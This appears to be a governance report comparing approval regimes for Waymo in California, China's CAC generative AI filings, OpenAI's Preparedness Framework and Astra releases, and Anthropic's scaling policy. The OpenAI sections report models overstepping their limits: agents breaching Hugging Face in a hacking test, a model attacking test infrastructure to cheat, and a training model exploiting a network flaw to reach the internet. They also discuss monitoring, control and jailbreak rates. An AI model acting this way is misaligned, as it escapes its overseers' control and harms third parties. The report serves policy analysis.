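The DMV could also act with less disruption this time. Its 2026 rules explicitly allow restrictions on location, speed, weather and fleet size, so it could ban the cars from freeways and leave the rest of the service running. A regulator that can only suspend the whole service has a reason to hesitate when a fault affects a small part of the driving.

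The ban has effectively added an approval stage. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will review the evidence before deciding whether they can return to freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Unlike the CPUC's 2023 approval, this approval depends on how the cars perform. Waymo has also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's DMV has no authority.

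### The six-part count

The approvals follow the current rules. Waymo and Cruise qualified under earlier ones but held the same five permits.

| Part of the six-part count | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals to start | 1: DMV (testing with a safety driver) | The same |
| Approvals to widen or release | 4: DMV (driverless testing), DMV (deployment), CPUC (carrier permit), CPUC (paid driverless rides). 2 more for each larger area: DMV, CPUC staff | The same 4 |
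| Who can stop it | Formal: DMV, CPUC, federal safety regulator, Alphabet as owner; airports and emergency officials within their own areas. De facto: none known | Formal: DMV, CPUC, federal safety regulator, General Motors as owner. De facto: none known |
| Deadline and silence rule | No start without the DMV's permit and a CPUC vote, however long they take; the vote came eight months after Waymo applied | The same rule |
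| Appeal | Rehearing by the CPUC, then the courts; opponents can use both. The DMV lifts its freeway ban if it accepts Waymo's corrections | The same route against the CPUC |
| Outcome | Paid driverless service since 2023; barred from California freeways since 11 November 2026 | Paid driverless service from 2022; suspended on 24 October 2023; owner ended funding in December 2024 |

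## China's filing system for public AI services

Most generative AI services in China need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they can open to the public. CAC gives that approval by accepting a "filing". It had accepted filings for 1,245 services by the end of October 2026, but it doesn't publish how many it turned away. The EU, by contrast, lets a developer release a general-purpose model without an authority's approval.

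### Services that have to file

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation in AGORA, 2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use a model. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

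The Measures don't define that phrase, but regulators and companies evidently read it broadly. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, lists a dictionary, Didi's customer service assistant and a model from the appliance maker Gree among the products that have gone through the lighter version of the procedure. (The guide comes from AppInChina, which sells services to foreign firms entering the Chinese market.)

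Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A tool that only a company's employees use therefore generally needs no filing (Sabio, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, 2026).

Filing began before chatbots became popular. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), traces it from rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 to rules on human-like AI companions in 2026. CAC's filing system now also covers services that run directly on phones.

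### One application

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained its own model for the medicines chatbot from the first section. It starts with a self-assessment, in which it builds sets of test questions, runs them on the model, and documents its training data and safeguards.

The company then submits the file to Shanghai's cyberspace office. Mok (2024), in *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing*, reports that providers located in the city have to apply there, so the company can't pick a more lenient province. The local office passes the application to the national office, CAC, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. If CAC accepts the application, it adds the service to a public list and assigns it a filing number. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently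 in the app or on its product page.

If the chatbot directly calls a model that another company has already filed, the Shanghai company only has to register with the local office, which issues a "launch number". Sabio writes that registration normally avoids a full review of the underlying model's training, though the company still needs its own safeguards for content and privacy. If the company fine-tunes the model or runs its own copy, it must make a full filing.

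### The pass marks

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports. Some of the companies that take the tests helped draft the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud.

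| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people and by software | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
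| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A company can't satisfy both of the last two rows by making its chatbot refuse everything political, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

A model can reach the 90% pass mark while failing every question on some risks. The question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, but only 40 must cover the two risks specific to sensitive services such as medical information (gross inaccuracy and unhelpful content). With the smallest bank, a medicines chatbot could fail all 40 and still score about 98% if its other answers passed. The standard also requires protective measures suited to medical use, but it sets no numerical mark for them.

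A model can also pass by luck, because the test uses a sample of questions. One that refuses 93% of forbidden questions overall has about a one in ten chance of refusing at least the required 285 out of 300. A company that runs the test itself could draw another sample if its model fails. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods, which makes resampling riskier for the company but doesn't rule out a lucky pass.

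After an important update, the company must repeat its own safety assessment, which may be the only check on the new version. CAC recorded changes to one filing in September and October 2026, alongside 133 new filings. Some developers probably file new versions as new services, so the figure doesn't prove that updates go unreviewed, but it raises the same concern as updates to Utah's prescription software.

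### When a filing is an approval

Filing usually means notifying an authority without waiting for its approval. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms work roughly this way, giving providers ten working days after launch to file the details. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to those rules, so a company reading only the text might conclude that it could launch before filing.

In practice, companies must register their models and services before offering them to consumers, according to Financial Express' *Apple Intelligence gets regulatory nod in China*, which draws on Reuters. Although it is called a filing, the procedure is therefore an approval stage. It amounts to the mandatory licensing that US Executive Order 14409 bars for frontier models.

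If a provider launches without a filing number, regulators can order it to correct the violation and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. App stores can also block the product. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked the required permits, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023).

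Enforcement has since grown. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. The campaign covered AI abuses in general, so the total doesn't show how many products had skipped filing.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. If the regulator doesn't answer, the company has no filing number and can't launch. The Measures also provide no appeal against a refusal, though general administrative law may offer one. Because CAC lists only completed filings, later applicants can't learn from the list why earlier ones failed.

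### What 1,245 filings leave out

The Cyberspace Administration of China published the latest official count on 20 November in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

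| By the end of | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, more than doubling over those ten months, which is consistent with companies increasingly building on models that others have filed.

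These figures don't give an acceptance rate because they don't include the number of applications. CAC would have accepted 96% of services if 1,300 had applied, but only 25% if 5,000 had. The total also excludes applications that companies withdrew and services that nobody submitted because a refusal seemed certain. ABC Color notes that it isn't a count of models or active companies either. The FCA's sandbox figures do include firms that applied but were not accepted.

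### Two months or eighteen

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a debate about whether China's regulators are putting AI "in chains" or giving it a "helping hand". There is some evidence for both.

Apple's long wait for approval is the best documented. The company began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in early 2025, and China suspended the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) reported on 15 July 2026 that approval came about 18 months after the first submissions. CAC didn't say when the features would reach users. In October, Apple's Tim Cook told an audience in Shanghai that the service had approval, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence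 approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

Apple isn't a typical applicant, though. It had to adapt its service to use models from Alibaba and Baidu, and that work may account for some of the 18 months. The commercial cost of the delay is also unclear, since Apple's shipments in China rose 24.4% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, before the approval.

The wait seems much shorter for Chinese companies. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's cyberspace office cut the average filing time to two months by giving applicants one-to-one guidance. Beijing is an important case because it had about 30% of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). But the average may, like the FCA's 90%, leave out applicants who never finished. It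 may also leave out the time companies spend preparing their files.

The growth of the list of filed services is the strongest evidence that filing has not stopped the market from growing. By June 2026, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI. However, a system that accepts hundreds of domestic services can still exclude foreign ones, and most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, are not officially available in China. Under the Interim Measures, CAC can also have other authorities block a service from abroad that breaks the rules.

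Even a two-month wait is a significant delay for a frontier developer. If the developer releases a new model every four months and each needs a new filing, its newest model is awaiting approval for half the year.

### Content and dangerous capabilities

Of the 31 risks in the standard, eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. The others concern discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), harm to other people's rights (seven), and the accuracy and usefulness of sensitive services (two).

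No item on the list specifically covers cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that evades its operators' control. The entries on terrorism and national security might apply to a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb, but a content test measures only how often a model gives a bad answer. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires measuring what the model could help a determined person do, including someone who has bypassed its refusals. A 90% pass mark would be far too low for such a test, because one correct answer could be enough to cause the harm.

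CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* judged that a 2024 draft of the standard dealt mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. It also put defamation and copyright infringement in this category, though many governments object to those. The final standard adds more detail on personal data and copyright in training data, but CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

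The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set the thresholds in advance, and a bad result could postpone deployment. The recommendation is not binding, but China would find it easier to adopt than most countries because public AI services there already have to wait for CAC before launching. China could add the tests to the existing filing without creating another approval stage.

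Filing would still not cover two ways of using a powerful model. A developer can run it internally indefinitely, because the Interim Measures exempt use that involves no public service. The Measures also don't mention open-weight release, the publication of a model's parameters for anyone to download. On the text alone, a Shanghai laboratory could apparently publish its weights without a filing, while a company using them to run a public chatbot in China would need one. If the model turned out to be dangerous, CAC could refuse the chatbot but couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

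### The six-part count

As with the two steps of the FCA's admission, the local and national offices count as one approval in a full filing.

| Part of the six-part count | Full filing | Registration of a product on a filed model |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals to start | None for internal development and testing | The same |
| Approvals to widen or release | 1: CAC (national office, through the local office) | 1: local cyberspace office |
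| Who can stop it | Formal: CAC, local cyberspace office, other ministries within their remits, app stores under their own terms. De facto: none known | The same, plus the model's supplier under its contract |
| Deadline and silence rule | None in the Interim Measures; silence means no launch. Average in Beijing: 2 months | None in the Interim Measures; silence means no launch |
| Appeal | None in the Interim Measures; general administrative law may provide one | The same |
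| Outcome | 1,245 services filed by 31 October 2026; refusals not published | 955 products registered by 31 October 2026; refusals not published |

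## OpenAI's internal release decisions, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.1 Astra

The developer decides whether to deploy a model when no authority has to approve it, as with general-purpose models in the EU or purely internal use in China. OpenAI has published the rules it follows in making this decision. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its highest level of cyber risk. Later that month it reportedly shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

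### A review that Microsoft went around

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on people in India through its search engine, Bing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, who report that Microsoft ran the test without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Both men left OpenAI and founded competitors, so they have reasons to be critical.

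If the account is right, the board had a formal veto, and Microsoft ignored it. Microsoft had the model, the search engine and the users, so it could start the test without the board. In China, by contrast, app stores can block a chatbot that has no filing number, so a developer can't simply skip the approval.

A small chance of bypassing a review can undo most of its benefit. In the first section's example, three independent reviewers who all had to agree passed 2.7% of unsafe systems. Suppose that one unsafe system in ten never reaches them. The share of unsafe systems that get out is then

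$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.027 \approx 0.124,$$

or more than four times as many. A fourth reviewer of the same quality would bring that down only to about 10.7%, while closing the bypass would bring it back to 2.7%.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first rules for releasing dangerous models in December 2023. Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that executives would decide on releases and the board could overrule them. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps that arrangement.

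The framework covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cyber, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

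A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model.

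A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, including tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent each route to harm, how well those measures work and how much risk remains.
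4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or somebody he designates, makes the decision.

OpenAI's release process is long but requires only one approval, from the company's leadership. The Safety Advisory Group, like Utah's medical licensing board, only gives advice. The framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", since the leadership may decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

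The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. This gives the board a formal veto but doesn't create an approval stage, because a release can go ahead without the committee's agreement.

Since October 2025, the committee's power has also rested on terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California before restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation that month. Under those terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the model meets the framework's thresholds. OpenAI can rewrite the framework by itself, but removing this power would break the terms.

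If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the framework also lets OpenAI lower its own, which could make it easier for OpenAI's next model to pass. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

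### Astra's August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach involved an unreleased model other than Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It happened during testing, before a release decision was needed, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which its models used tools.

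Then, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the finding and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
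| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was the first of these announcements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Experts also watched it break out of a well-defended browser's protections and take control of the underlying computer.

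OpenAI partly followed its own instruction to halt. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new controls and was going ahead, while many other workloads were still waiting. On one reading, the full halt never applied, because OpenAI could fairly say that it was specifying the new controls as it went and hadn't yet designated Astra as Critical. By the time it did, on 1 September, it had safeguards that it considered sufficient.

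The weakness in this answer is that OpenAI also decided when to designate the model Critical. The rule applies only after that designation, so it doesn't bind a company much if the company can delay the designation until it has met the requirements. Nothing suggests that OpenAI timed the designation for this purpose, and it took precautions from the day after its first finding, but the rule could not have prevented such a delay.

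OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced the revision 11 days after its first public warning about Astra, then designated and released the model under the 2025 thresholds. The framework's appendix of suggested safeguards covers only the High level, so the public could learn what a Critical model required only from OpenAI's blog posts. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework in progress to codify the new training practices.

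Astra still reached its first customers only 27 days after OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, less than the 30 days a European authority has to answer an application for a real-world test.

### One model, two releases

For ordinary work, the limited stage lasted about a day. Astra went first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that a day later it was reaching Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans. One day can show whether a service crashes under load, but it can't reveal much about misuse, so the evidence for letting the public use Astra came almost entirely from tests before the launch.

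OpenAI was much more careful with the advanced cyber functions, which it planned to give first to a small group of testers and then to more people doing defensive security work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got the same underlying model with safeguards that block requests for these functions. Like California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving, this restricts only the riskiest use. But it's easy to see whether a car is on a freeway, whereas Astra's restrictions depend on software recognising a dangerous request.

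In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting past Astra's refusals would be about 59%, since $1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$.

The real chance should be lower because refusals are only the first layer. Separate classifiers check for misuse, and for high-risk users OpenAI monitors a wider context than a single request, so a suspicious account's tenth attempt should be harder than its first. OpenAI has warned that these extra layers may also stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

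Astra also had to pass a new check before internal use. OpenAI's safety overview of the model describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model does what its developers intend and stays within the limits they set. This adds an approval stage earlier in the process, closer to the point at which the Hugging Face breach happened.

### The version that stayed inside

One reason OpenAI gave for trusting Astra was that it stayed within its limits. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the Hugging Face breach and gave the models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the breach, and a model that behaves well in one simulation may not in another.

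On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had shown the same kind of behaviour in internal tests, where it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

So the good results of one version didn't carry over to the next. Utah's prescription pilot and China's filing system both leave some doubt about whether an updated model gets a fresh review. OpenAI's framework is stricter and covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless the existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. In this case, the company tested the update and held it back.

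The public accounts don't identify the individual tests or the person who decided. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against release, and the board could have stopped it, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether either did.

The timing suggests that an incident involving a research model may also have influenced the reported decision to shelve the release. On 20 September, the model, which was still in training, used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which doesn't identify the research model as GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported decision came during that halt.

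On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed GPT-6.1 Astra as held back. OpenAI could still release the model if later tests satisfied the company. Grande (2026) reported that, at the end of that month, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models when they called for stricter rules.

### Could anyone have refused Altman?

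The case for internal vetoes is stronger than critics sometimes allow. OpenAI delayed its most valuable product without a regulator ordering it to. It reports that the new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These are the company's own claims, but outsiders can see a delayed release, and the delay gives competitors time to catch up.

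Insiders also know more than regulators and learn it sooner. OpenAI paused the non-compliant Astra work within a day of its first finding, while California's DMV took six days to ban Waymo from freeways after the first November incident, which was quick for a public agency.

Time limits inside OpenAI's training system are now even shorter. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The default is to stop, unlike the EU's 30-day rule for real-world tests, under which a test can proceed if the regulator doesn't respond. IT之家 reports that a system called Control Room can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

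The objection remains that one company writes the rules, applies them and can change them. Changes to the framework go through the same process as releases, so the chief executive who may release a model may also approve new criteria for releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's list of risks, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The change didn't require approval from anyone outside the company. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Another safety researcher, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service.

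The rules also leave much to judgement. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version clearer than the first, and better on the dangers of misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". For Astra, OpenAI found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no threshold that would let an outsider check whether 91.5% is sufficient. Such difficulties aren't unique to OpenAI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that safety practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management.

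A case in which someone inside OpenAI stopped a release that the leadership wanted would settle the argument. Neither Astra decision is known to be such a case. In both, the leadership may have been worried and chosen to wait, so that no veto was needed. Outsiders would see the same thing if the advisory group had talked a reluctant Altman out of the October release. In the reported India test, a review did conflict with what Microsoft wanted to do, and Microsoft went ahead. The test involved a different company and an earlier arrangement, but it remains the best available evidence of what happens when a review and a company disagree.

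Outside pressure may also have contributed to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. By August, OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach, and releasing a model that had failed a test of staying within its limits would have been a serious legal and political risk. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the suit came after the decision to shelve the model. But if fear of such a suit helped stop the release, those who could sue deserve some of the credit.

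The law has also begun to limit how freely OpenAI can change its rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and give reasons for material changes. OpenAI meets this requirement with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) explained when it introduced that document in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The Act restricts OpenAI less when it changes practices that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

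Outside evaluators will at least make it easier to judge OpenAI's next decision. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. ITPro says the evaluators will have deep access and publish reports, but mentions no power to hold back a model. If METR reported a serious problem and OpenAI released the model anyway, the public would know, and OpenAI may wait to avoid that.

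However, a company that can end its own pause will find the pause harder to maintain as competitors catch up. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common industry limits in late November. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of pausing at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The decisions of 2026 show that OpenAI's leadership was willing to wait for weeks in one case and at least several weeks in the other. They are much weaker evidence that its procedures could restrain leaders who had decided to release.

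### The six-part count

| Part of the six-part count | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals to start | 1: OpenAI (alignment evaluation before internal use) | The same |
| Approvals to widen or release | 1: OpenAI's leadership (release). Another for any wider access that the Safeguards Report doesn't cover | 1: OpenAI's leadership (release), not given |
| Who can stop it | Formal: OpenAI's leadership, the board and its Safety and Security Committee. De facto: possibly government agencies, which OpenAI planned to involve in testing | Formal: the same. De facto: possibly state attorneys general, through the threat of a lawsuit |
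| Deadline and silence rule | No deadline. No release without the leadership's decision; silence from the board lets it proceed | The same |
| Appeal | None outside the company; the board can reverse the leadership's decision | The same |
| Outcome | Released to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and more widely from the next day; advanced cyber functions kept to a smaller group | October 2026 release shelved; still held back on 18 November |

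## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models: released in stages, then suspended by the government

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The company had its own approval rules and had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government's help.

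### Two approvals and a notification

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current approval rules. It took effect on 8 July, after the events of June, but lists no changes to who approves a release. The policy centres on a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all the company's publicly deployed models every three to six months. Staff write the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must then approve the report. They also make the "ultimate determination" about any resulting deployment plans.

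If Anthropic releases a new model between reports, the officer should still have to agree to the release, because the officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. If the model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must also publish an analysis of its risks.

OpenAI's framework requires one approval for a release, and Anthropic's requires two. The second approval may add little, because the officer who gives it works for the company Amodei runs, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if he and the officer disagree.

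Once the two decision-makers have approved a Risk Report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Neither body normally votes on the report, but both must approve it if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. This rule is sensible because that argument is easy to abuse. But it also gives the decision-makers a reason to describe the risk as small in absolute terms, because then they can approve the report by themselves.

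The board can overrule Amodei, as any company's board can overrule its chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that the Trust can't dismiss him but can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. To stop a release, the Trust might have to replace directors, and the new board would then have to overrule Amodei. That could change the company's direction over several months, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for next week.

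The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but can't block anything.

Anthropic's board has more control over the policy than over individual releases. Amodei and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve such changes himself.

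### What the February rewrite changed

The chief executive and the officer also made the decisions under the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026. That version required them to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". The current version requires them to share it "promptly" after approving it, so the directors are no longer guaranteed a chance to object before a release.

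The better-known change is the removal of Anthropic's commitment to pause. The old policy required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the removal a reason for concern, because a company that breaks a public promise to pause can expect scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A company that admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead won't provoke the same reaction.

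In its defence, Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. (OpenAI's rules for Critical models have the same weakness.) Williams and Freund largely accept these arguments. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already had an escape clause if competitors went ahead without equivalent safeguards. They would still have liked a rule requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level, which would have been a small burden on Anthropic.

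Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has built a model that could automate its own research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says it may pause whenever it thinks it should.

Neither promise helps much with hacking, because the policy has no threshold for it. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has two cyber thresholds. The old version of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability Anthropic was assessing, not as a full category, and the rewrite dropped even that. So when Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, its policy didn't determine who should have access to it.

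### Partners first

Anthropic still kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In April 2026 it released the model to a limited group of businesses and governments, warning about its ability to find security weaknesses, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic спря достъпа до водещи АІ модели заради забрана за чуждестранна употреба*, which relays Bloomberg. The partners belonged to a programme called Project Glasswing. Restricting access this way lets defenders look for flaws in their own software before attackers get the same tool, but it depends on the partners keeping their access secure.

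Amodei has since cited the delay of Mythos, which no regulator ordered, as a safety decision that cost the company money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Anthropic also told the government what it had built. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks complained that this had alarmed everyone but conceded there was some truth in it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

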